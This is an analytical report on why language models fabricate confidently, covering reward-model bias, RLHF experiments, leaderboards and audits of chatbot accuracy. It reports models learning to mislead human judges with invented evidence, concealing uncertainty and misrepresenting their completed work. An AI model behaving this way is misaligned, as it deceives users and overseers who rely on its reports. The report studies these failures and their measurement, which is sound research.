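Reward models allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can change a few words of an answer and keep the rest the same. Zhou and colleagues used the OpenAssistant reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying the opening words, such as "I think it's". Replies with plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86.

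Under the usual formula linking scores to choices, a lead of 5.89 points implies that a rater would pick the plain version more than 99% of the time. The annotators' actual preference against expressions of doubt was much weaker. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the annotators were comparing whole texts. But a reward model could well turn a slight human tendency into a nearly invariable one, since it cannot check whether a hedged answer is right.

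Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added numerical confidence scores to pairs of better and worse answers. When the same answer appeared twice, once with a score of 7 to 10 and once with 0 to 3, the reward models they tested consistently gave the high-confidence copy the higher reward, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better one low, the models gave the worse answer the higher reward much more often than they did without scores.

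Leng and colleagues describe this as a bias towards high confidence, but their test only compared high confidence with low, so a penalty for low confidence would produce the same result. That explanation would fit better with what Zhou and colleagues found. Leng and colleagues also point out that preference datasets generally contain no confidence scores. The models had therefore probably never seen raters choose between confidence scores of 9 and 2, and must have carried the bias over from other signs of doubt.

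These reward models are old by now. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one at the top of a current ranking of reward models, RewardBench 2. They took right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of them. A good reward model should give scores in this order:

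r(right) ≥ r(right, with doubt) ≥ r(wrong, with doubt) ≥ r(wrong)

All five models got the last step backwards, scoring a direct wrong answer above the same answer expressed with doubt. When the right answer began with the hedge, their accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one also fell, by 22.6% on average. The bias against doubt has therefore persisted in recent reward models, at least the open ones. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs, so it is unclear whether those have the same bias.

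The bias is cheap to reduce. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before it computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for answers with the hedge and for the same answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that part of each list before scoring:

h − (p · h)p

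This made all five models penalise doubt less, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. When a model had ranked the right answer first, it still scored direct answers higher than hedged ones, but when it had ranked a wrong answer first, it now scored hedged answers higher. A developer would need only a small set of examples, and no retraining, to fix this part of the problem.

### What the assistant learns

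A biased reward model matters only if the assistant picks up the bias. Fein and colleagues didn't test whether it does, but Leng and colleagues did. They compared versions of two open models from before and after preference training, asking each version to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 with every answer. The earlier versions gave a range of ratings, while the later ones gave mostly high ratings. Zhou and colleagues found a similar change in wording among GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, where the versions trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often than doubt and the earlier versions did the opposite.

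Since training changes many things at once, a before-and-after comparison can't pin the change on the reward. Leng and colleagues therefore also changed the reward. In one version of their method, the reward model scores the answer without its stated confidence, which gives a score r̂. If s is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ is a running average of recent scores, the new reward is

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

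Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to an answer that scores one point above the average and subtracts 0.8 points from one that scores one point below it. The lower-scoring answer would gain 0.8 points by stating 10% confidence instead. The second version retrains the reward model itself to give higher scores when good answers state high confidence and when bad answers state low confidence.

Compared with ordinary training on human preferences, both versions reduced calibration error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the second version reduced Llama's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. Leng and colleagues also trained a control model with the same requests for a confidence figure but the ordinary reward model. The control was less well calibrated, so the reward seems to cause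 part of the overconfidence.

Leng and colleagues' method can still reward confident fabrication because it relies on the reward model's score, whereas RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, compares each answer with an answer key. If the reward model gives an invented acronym an above-average score, the assistant still gets more reward for expressing high confidence in it.

Newer models are still overconfident, though preference training hasn't been shown to explain this. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that larger models, including GPT-4o, were better calibrated than smaller ones but still systematically overconfident on open-ended questions.

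### Do answers become more convincing without becoming more correct?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that training on human approval teaches models to make wrong answers more persuasive. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and articles and to argue for its answers. One version was trained with a reward model based on general preferences, and another with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments. They also trained a second model of the same size to write programs, rewarding it for passing two simple tests.

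People then judged the outputs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to check each reading answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. In all three cases people approved more outputs after training, while correctness barely improved. The last two columns show how often they accepted outputs that were wrong:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
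|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Invented evidence was one reason judges accepted wrong answers. The model also made up quotations and figures before training, but judges sometimes found them nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics on the economic benefits, and the judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Judges had the passage in front of them and earned twice as much for a correct decision on a reading question as for a wrong one, but they didn't have time to check everything.

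In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The training program cut off each story so early that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it had no basis for scoring whether an answer was correct. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

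This seriously weakens the original claim. Ordinary preference training doesn't have to make a model more persuasive at the expense of accuracy, and when the model can find the right answer, being right may be the easier way to earn reward. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also say that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in production systems trained on users' feedback.

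The faulty setup also resembles the situation in which models fabricate. With an acronym such as "PGGB", the model, the raters and the reward model may all lack the answer, so training can reward only plausibility. Even then, the model would not necessarily learn to mislead. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

### Leaderboards built on votes

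Raters work for a developer or a research team, but anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. Wen and colleagues note that companies use these ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models. A reward model in their own study was trained on the site's votes.

The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, which turns wins and losses into points. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of wins is

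1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The formula has the same form as the one for reward models, and neither includes a term for truth. A false answer counts against a model only if voters notice the error. According to Wen and colleagues, voters are often untrained and anonymous, and spend perhaps a minute on the task. A voter who doesn't know the answer and doesn't look it up rates the reply on its clarity, its tone and how well it seems to fit the question.

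A made-up example shows how much depends on checking. Two models are equally good except on 10% of prompts, where neither has the answer. On those, the first model fabricates and the second says "I don't know". Voters who don't check choose the fabrication 80% of the time, and voters who check always choose the abstention. The first model's results would then be:

| Share of voters who check | Overall wins for the model that fabricates | Elo difference |
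|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 21 points ahead |
| A quarter | 51% | 7 points ahead |
| Half | 49% | 7 points behind |

In this example, fabrication wins most votes until about three in eight voters check the answer. The 80% is a guess, and a different figure would move the break-even point. But the example suggests that a voting site could reverse the incentive without changing its formula if its users were better informed or saw the right answer before they voted.

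Leaderboards can adjust for features that influence voters without making an answer better, such as length or formatting. They usually add those features to the rating formula, so that the rating estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long and similarly formatted. This can remove the advantage a model gains by padding its answers, but it can't separate a true date from an invented one, because the two have the same length and style. Adjusting for expressions of doubt as well would remove the penalty for hedging, but wouldn't reward a model for hedging where doubt is warranted.

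Correcting one bias in a reward model's response to style can also create another, as efforts to correct for length show. Fein and colleagues gave their five reward models short and long versions of correct answers to mathematics problems. The oldest model had the familiar bias towards long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that bias, favoured short answers and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long right one. To notice such a problem, developers would need to check the corrected scores against known right answers.

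### How users read a confident answer

Unlike raters and voters, users may act on the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested how an answer's wording affects whether people rely on it. They showed 25 people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of a reply from an imaginary assistant called Marvin. Participants said whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer later.

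Participants relied on nearly 90% of replies that began with an expression of certainty, and looked up the answer for about 90% of those that began with doubt. They relied on replies with plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as on those that expressed certainty. Readers evidently treat the absence of doubt as confidence, so a developer has to get an assistant to express doubt when it has reason to, not just stop it from saying "I'm certain".

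In 2023, Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine language models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude. When they asked the questions in the ordinary way, only about 5% of the answers expressed either certainty or doubt. When they also prompted the models to indicate how sure they were, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

Users can judge answers better when the wording reflects the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in a model's answers matched accuracy less closely than the model's internal confidence did. When the researchers worded each explanation to match the model's confidence, the gap narrowed for all three models tested, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was still generally less accurate than the model's.

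A 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), also found that people adjusted their trust and reliance when a model expressed uncertainty. The same paper cites Si and colleagues (2024), who found that help from a language model made people better at checking claims, but made them worse when the model was convincingly wrong.

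### When a mistake costs the user something

If people dislike doubt mainly because they can't see how it helps them, they should value it more once errors carry a penalty. Zhou and colleagues tested this by turning the capital-city task into a game. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking up the answer, which is the same rule as the net score. Half of Marvin's 50 answers were wrong, so a player who relied on all of them would finish with zero, while one who relied only on the right ones would finish with 25. After each round, players learned whether they had decided well.

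For one group of 25 people, Marvin's answers sounded certain only when they were right and doubtful only when they were wrong. These players made the right decision 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on nearly every certain answer and almost none of the doubtful ones. A doubtful answer worked much like an abstention because it led players to look elsewhere, and players with something to lose used it well.

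Two other groups met a less reliable Marvin, which made five mistakes of one kind in the first 20 rounds and then used certainty and doubt correctly:

| Marvin's early mistakes | Right decisions in the unreliable rounds | Right decisions in the later, reliable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Certain about wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Doubtful about right answers | 66% | 98% |

Players who saw needless doubt did worse at first but recovered completely, while those who saw false certainty were still making more mistakes at the end. The false-certainty group also relied more often on answers marked as doubtful, so false certainty seems to have made Marvin's other signals less useful too. For a developer that wants users to trust its assistant, these results suggest that too much doubt is better than too much confidence.

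The game favoured doubt more than ordinary use would, because players found out immediately whether Marvin was right, while someone who asks an assistant about an acronym usually doesn't. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. This probably made players look more skilful overall.

### Do people accept "I don't know"?

In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered ratings more than any other fault. These refusals were replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" to reasonable requests, like summarising a news article. A person can object to such a reply and still accept "I don't know" when the assistant can't answer a question. To test whether people accept honest abstention, researchers would have to ask them to choose between an abstention and a fabrication, then ask again after revealing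 that the fabrication was false.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) draws on linguistics research to argue that hedging helps people stay credible, while a strongly worded claim attracts more scrutiny if it turns out to be wrong. The game with Marvin only partly supports the idea that users give an assistant the same credit for hedging.

People looking for errors seem to mind how an assistant presents them. Müller and colleagues had 193 adults with no professional background in AI try to provoke hallucinations and then rate the assistant on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for ease of verifying sources, and 0.09 for absence of deceptive presentation. Nobody checked whether the answers were true, so these ratings measure impressions, but they suggest that the preference for assured answers is weaker among people who have a reason to be suspicious.

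All these studies measured choices within a session. The longest interaction was the 50 rounds with Marvin, and by long-term harm Zhou and colleagues mean harm that lasted into the later rounds. None followed people over months to see whether they stopped using an assistant after often being told "I don't know" or after acting on a fabrication. The claim that abstaining would drive customers away is about continued use, so a preference between two answers is poor evidence for it.

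The difference in timing also favours fabrication in developers' feedback data. Users vote or give a thumbs-up within minutes, when an abstention has already disappointed them but a false answer usually hasn't.

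## Measurements of systems in use: what developers and outsiders find

Developers can find false answers by checking a sample of real conversations, without relying on users' ratings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 4.5% of the factual claims made by gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, contained an error when the model had web search. Three outside audits of chatbots in 2025 and 2026 found faults in 30% to 45% of answers. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because one wrong claim is enough to make a long answer faulty and because outsiders tend to ask harder questions.

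### How a developer checks real conversations

The developer takes a sample of production traffic, removes names and other identifying details, and has the new model reply to the same prompts. A grader, also a language model, picks out the factual claims in each reply, searches the web for evidence and marks the errors. People then judge some of the same claims to check how reliable the grader is.

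OpenAI gives the most detail about grading for two public prompt sets, LongFact and FActScore (which asks for biographies of notable people). One copy of o3 lists the relevant claims in an answer. Another copy receives these claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full answer. It searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

Measurements can miss fabrications at every step, starting with the sample. If one conversation in 10,000 asks what a small organisation's initials stand for, a model could invent an answer every time and barely change the overall error rate. The sample may also leave out some kinds of use entirely. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a sample containing only text conversations, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models.

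Checking claims by web search fails where the web has no information. If an assistant invents the founding date of a village shop, or a detail about the user's landlord, there may be no page that contradicts it, and the grader can at best mark the claim "unsure". A developer that counts only claims marked "false" will leave this one out of the error rate. Kalai and colleagues theorize that models are most likely to guess about facts that rarely appear in text, so the check is probably weakest where fabrication is most common.

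A grader may also make the same mistakes as the model it grades, since both were trained on similar text and may find the same unreliable web page. In the LongFact and FActScore tests, o3 graded both its own answers and GPT-5's. If this made the grading lenient, the leniency presumably favoured o3, so it wouldn't explain why GPT-5 did better.

On the production-like prompts, OpenAI's grader and its human checkers agreed on about 75% of claims. Staff reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That is a good reason to use the grader, but disagreement on one claim in four is a lot when the rate being estimated is 4.5%. If the people judged fewer than a quarter of the claims wrong, a grader that approved every claim would have agreed with them more often than OpenAI's did.

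An imperfect grader distorts the rates in a predictable way. If e is the true share of wrong claims, m the share of wrong claims that the grader misses, and f the share of right claims that it marks wrong, then

measured rate = (1 − m) × e + f × (1 − e)

Suppose an old model gets 10% of its claims wrong and a new one 3%, and the grader misses 20% of wrong claims and flags 2% of correct ones. The measured error rates are then 9.8% and 4.3%. The grader ranks the models correctly, but the measured rate falls by 56% while the true rate falls by 70%. False alarms therefore make an improvement look smaller. Missed errors exaggerate it only if the grader misses a larger share of the new model's errors than of the old one's, which could happen if a better model's errors are harder to spot. A comparison between two models graded in the same way is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone.

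### GPT-5 against o3

These are OpenAI's results for its two reasoning models on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web search:

| Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a minor or major error | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |

One row counts claims that contain an error, and the other counts answers that contain a major error. If every answer contained ten claims and errors fell at random, a claim-level rate of 4.5% would put at least one error in 37% of answers. Only 4.8% of answers had a major one. So either most of the errors were minor, or they clustered in a few answers, or many answers made only one or two claims.

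The fast version, gpt-5-main, improved less. Its claim-level rate was 26% below GPT-4o's, and 44% fewer of its answers had a major error. OpenAI says this version answers most questions, so the large drops in the table apply to a smaller share of the answers users saw.

On LongFact and FActScore, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, both with search and without it. Its gain was much smaller on SimpleQA without web access, where it got 40% of questions wrong, against 46% for o3. Search can't be the whole reason for this difference, because the larger gain also appeared without search. A more likely reason is that an open-ended question lets the model leave out a detail it doesn't know, while SimpleQA asks for that detail directly.

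OpenAI says that reducing factual errors was one of its aims in training GPT-5, and some of the largest gains came where it trained against a particular failure. It gave the model tasks with disabled tools or missing inputs and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. When the browsing tool was broken, the rate of deceptive answers fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions with no answer, the rate at which the model correctly abstained rose only from 44% to 53%. Training a model to admit that a tool is broken seems to have less effect on its general willingness to decline to answer.

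OpenAI's figures may also not be comparable from one card to the next. Aigazine, a website that reported on OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2, gives GPT-5 Thinking an error in 1.1% of claims and a major error in 7.3% of answers. If those numbers are right, the model's claim-level rate was three-quarters lower than in the first card, but its answer-level rate was 50% higher. A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain both differences, so the prompts, the grader or the way of counting claims probably changed.

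### When answers grow longer

Suppose each claim has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others, and an answer contains n claims. The chance that the answer contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A model can become more reliable per claim and still give users nearly as many flawed answers if it makes more claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

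Read literally, "23% more likely to be correct" would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims had been correct, because no model can exceed 100%. OpenAI more likely means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. On that reading, an invented starting point of 20 claims per answer with 5% of them wrong gives:

| Claims per answer | Wrong claims | Answers with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
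| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 20 | 3.85% | 54% |
| 25 | 3.85% | 62% |

The share of flawed answers would have fallen by about 15% if answers had stayed the same length, but by only about 3%, as OpenAI found, if they contained a quarter more claims. The extra claims can therefore explain the small drop, provided that answers did gain that many.

The card doesn't give the number of claims, but it reports that GPT-5.5's answers were between 1% and 15% longer than GPT-5.4's on four versions of HealthBench, a set of medical tests. Health questions may differ from flagged conversations, and a model can fit more claims into the same space. The small fall may also have another cause. If nearly every answer in the flagged set contained an error to begin with, fewer wrong claims would barely lower the share of answers with an error. Starting from a share of 90%, GPT-5.5 would need only about 18% more claims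 to limit the fall to 3%.

Neither rate is enough by itself. A model can lower its claim-level rate by padding its answers. If one of five claims is false and the model adds five obviously true ones, its rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the user still reads the same falsehood. The answer-level rate counts a page of useful advice with one wrong date the same as a single invented sentence. A developer that published both rates, along with the average number of claims per answer, would let readers see which had changed.

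### Conversations that users flagged

In May 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant, a new default model for ChatGPT. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims.

OpenAI also promised "tighter answers" in the announcement, and shorter answers will contain fewer false claims even if the model is no more reliable. Length probably doesn't explain the drop in false claims in medicine, though. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers on the HealthBench tests were 6% to 21% longer than its predecessor's, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update to ChatGPT.

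The 37.3% fall doesn't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong overall, because it covers only flagged conversations, in which an earlier model made a mistake that a user noticed and reported. If users flagged 200 conversations out of a million, the number of unflagged conversations with errors could be 300 or 100,000.

A test set built from errors that users flagged in an old model can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the two models each make an error in 50 of 1,000 conversations, with only ten conversations in common, and users flag all 50 of the old model's errors. On those 50 conversations the new model makes 80% fewer errors, but the set leaves out the other 40 conversations it gets wrong. The developer can reduce the distortion by running the old model again on the same prompts, since it will get some of them right the second time, but this doesn't help with errors the old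 model makes every time.

Flagged conversations are still useful for checking whether a developer has dealt with the faults that users complain about. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, OpenAI reported how often the model made any error in a flagged conversation and how often it repeated the error that the user had flagged. Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so it must often have avoided the known mistake and made another in the same answer. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained on flagged errors, but this result is what one would expect if user complaints guided correction, because unreported errors would get less attention.

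The August update brought larger gains. OpenAI tested it on three sets of prompts: typical fact-heavy conversations, flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The new version of Sol had about 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. Luna, the smaller model, had rates over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that it chose these prompts to be difficult and that the values "do not reflect production prevalence". These cards therefore show improvement but don't give an overall error rate to compare with GPT-5's.

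### Simulating a release

OpenAI has another method that comes closer to ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it uniformly sampled past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had Sol rewrite the last reply in each. It then used a language model to check the replies for misbehaviour, including invented facts. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 and compared the results, so that faults in the method would affect both models alike.

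Sol concealed uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often. Concealed uncertainty is close to confident fabrication, but OpenAI's judge identifies both behaviours by reading the model's chain of thought (the working it writes before answering). The judge can catch a model that writes "I'm not sure of this date" in its working and then gives the user the date without a caveat. If the working shows no doubt, the judge has much less evidence.

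A change of 10% is also small for this method. OpenAI's simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the actual rates by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations removes some of that error, though probably not all. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten, and did not correct for testing many behaviours, so one or two of its findings could be due to chance.

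Invented facts seem to have become slightly more common in both releases. The GPT-5.5 card reports a possible increase in "fabricated facts" on representative prompts, which OpenAI suspects is a false alarm caused by removing personal details from the conversations. OpenAI again plays down the increases it found for GPT-5.6, because fabricated facts are very rare and its judge for them is less precise than the others. Both explanations are reasonable, but this is the category closest to confident fabrication, and OpenAI's measurements of it in ordinary conversations were still too imprecise to distinguish a real increase from noise.

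Developers can better measure some faults, such as flattery, which, unlike a false date, can be recognized from the reply alone. While preparing GPT-5, OpenAI measured flattery in live traffic as well as on stored prompts. In early A/B tests, flattery fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has the advantage of not selling a chatbot. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested issues, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People then marked the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

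TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish broadcaster's account of the results, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. If each chatbot answered all 22 questions on each of the 70 days, there would be about 7,700 answers, which is a lot to mark by hand but covers very few questions.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive ones. Their mistakes were often out-of-date facts presented as current. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, though it had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. Several also gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

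One of Gemini's answers went beyond giving an old figure and came close to inventing one. Asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 and reported 12,210. The subtraction was right, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. No official source contained that figure, yet Gemini stated it as fact, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt such an exact number.

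Full Fact asked chatbots every day when England last won a major football trophy, and several answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Farquhar and colleagues used such variation to detect answers a model was making up. With a live chatbot, though, a change may also come from different search results or an update to the model. Users who ask once see only one answer, and Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that right and wrong answers came in the same confident tone.

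Full Fact (2026) had already tested in August whether publishing a correction helps. Its staff asked chatbots about fake images and false claims spreading online, both before and after the charity had written about them. They recorded 39 major errors over five months, and some persisted after the correction was online. Most of these errors are probably repetitions of other people's falsehoods, and the count doesn't show how often chatbots fail. But the persistence matters for fabrication too, because developers rely on web search as a remedy, and a chatbot still has to find the accurate page and use it instead of the false ones.

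### News audits and their opposite trends

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests how chatbots handle claims known to be false. NewsGuard (2025) reported in September that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of their answers to prompts about controversial news, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the chatbots became less likely to refuse to answer.

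The fall in refusals may explain much of the rise in false answers. Suppose a chatbot refuses 30 of 100 prompts, repeats the false claim in 20 and corrects it in 50. If it then answers all 100 and gets half of the additional answers wrong, false answers rise from 20 to 35 and correct ones from 50 to 65. The chatbot is no worse on the prompts it answered before, and its overall accuracy has risen. Accuracy scoring rewards this change, though in this case web search and pressure to discuss current events may have contributed more than benchmarks.

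The average rose, but not every developer's model repeated false claims more often. Notebookcheck reports that Claude did so in 10% of cases, unchanged from the year before, while ChatGPT was at 40%. A chatbot can therefore become more current without repeating more false claims.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found the opposite trend. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* gives 45% as the headline figure of their October 2025 study of answers about the news. In a narrower comparison with an earlier round, the share of answers with serious errors fell from 51% to 37%. Chatbots could have improved at answering ordinary questions about the news while becoming more likely to repeat a false claim put to them. The two audits measure different abilities, so neither trend shows whether fabrication in general became more or less common.

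The difference is even clearer for individual chatbots. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, put more than 3,100 questions about politics, health, foreign affairs and other news topics to four chatbots. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date or number. Here are its results beside those of NewsGuard's audit:

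| Chatbot | False claims repeated (NewsGuard, 2025) | Answers with a factual error (Forum AI, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 9% |
| Gemini | 17% | 25% |
| Claude | 10% | 41% |
| Grok | 33% | 43% |

ChatGPT had the worst result of these four in the first audit and the best in the second, while Claude went from best to nearly worst. Newer versions of the models account for some of this. The audits also tested different tasks, and a chatbot that is good at rejecting a well-known hoax can still get dates wrong in a long summary. Someone who uses a single audit to choose the more truthful assistant could easily pick the wrong one for their purpose.

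Forum AI graded the answers with its own language models, which it adjusted until they agreed with its experts' consensus 86% of the time. That is higher than the 75% OpenAI reported for its grader, but Forum AI had tuned its models for agreement, and an expert consensus is easier to match than individual opinions. Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI benefits commercially from demand for outside evaluation, and OpenAI benefits from favourable results.

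Forum AI found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain factual errors. This could be because polish hides carelessness, but it could equally be because longer, more detailed answers make more claims. Either way, readers who take polish as a sign of accuracy will trust the answers most likely to contain errors, much as the crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive texts.

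### Why outsiders report higher rates

Most outside audits report the share of answers that contain errors, while OpenAI's best-known figures report the share of claims that are wrong. A rate of 30% on the first measure and 4.5% on the second can therefore describe equally reliable models. If an answer to a news question contains ten claims, and errors are independent, Forum AI's 30% of answers corresponds to about 3.5% of claims, which is below the 4.5% that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking. The number ten is a guess and the questions were different, so this doesn't show that the two results agree.

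Definitions of failure also differ. OpenAI's answer-level figure for GPT-5 includes only major errors, while Forum AI counts any verifiable error. Some audits also count failures other than factual errors. The Straits Times reports that chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of Forum AI's election questions, but that about 36% of the answers to such questions contained a factual error. Full Fact marks an answer down for leaving out a caveat, while OpenAI's grader might pass the same answer if each stated claim was true.

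Outside auditors also choose which questions to ask. On a limited budget, they learn little by asking for the capital of France, so they ask about recent events, changing rules and known hoaxes. Production traffic includes many easy questions, as well as requests for poems or emails that may involve no facts. The error rate an auditor finds therefore fairly describes the risk to someone asking about asylum payments, but not the risk in an average conversation.

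Auditors and developers may also test different versions of a model. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a reasoning one for each question, and switched users to smaller versions once they reached a usage limit. An auditor who used the free service may therefore have tested a weaker model than the one behind the developer's headline results. The same could happen with the August 2026 update, which gives paying users Sol and free users a different model, apparently Luna. Luna's error rates fell by only half as much as Sol's on two of OpenAI's three sets of prompts.

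These differences all tend to raise the outsiders' figures, but outsiders can also miss errors. Auditors usually write clearer questions than ordinary users do. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, which found that their accuracy was very fragile when the prompt was imperfect and varied considerably between world regions. A test of well-phrased questions about Britain or the United States could therefore understate the errors that other users encounter.

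Error counts also don't show whether the chatbot could have abstained. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, ran more than 22,000 prompts about public services, and Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that chatbots rarely admitted that they didn't know something and that long answers added to the risk of error. If abstentions are that rare in ordinary use, a developer could learn from production traffic how often the model declined and how often it would have been wrong had it answered, which no published error rate shows. The developer could estimate the second figure by having the model answer anyway in a private test, as Kalai and colleagues did when they told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess.

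## Case histories: how fabrications are found, patched and return

Five public cases from 2023 to 2026 give some idea of what a developer does about one false answer after a complaint, which an error rate averaged over thousands of answers can't show. All involve OpenAI or Google, and only two are clear cases of confident fabrication: ChatGPT's invented accusations against real people, and a similar accusation against a US senator by Gemma, a Google model. One of the others concerns flattery, and two concern Google's search summaries, which mostly repeated or oversimplified what web pages said. The cases are still worth comparing because developers use the same few repairs for all these faults.

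### Repairs, from quickest to slowest

The quickest repair is a block, in which a program outside the model stops the answer if it finds a forbidden name in the reply or a forbidden topic in the question. A block hides the fabrication but leaves the model unchanged, and it also stops true answers on the same subject. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* reproduces a Google document from November 2026 that lists limiting when a summary appears as an "immediate" response to inaccuracies. Blocking is less of a problem for a search engine than for a chatbot, because the user still gets the ordinary results.

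A developer can also change the standing instructions, the text that the system places before every conversation. OpenAI did this overnight in the GPT-4o case. The effect is usually partial. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for an error in each question, for example, GPT-5's net score improved, but the model still answered too often when the penalty was high. New standing instructions also apply to conversations where nothing was wrong.

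Withdrawing a model can be almost as fast if the developer has an older version to put back. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took around 24 hours. This removes the fault from the service if the older version doesn't share it, but users lose whatever the new version did better. Some users also become attached to a particular model. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after users objected to its plan to remove popular older models. Developers can't withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

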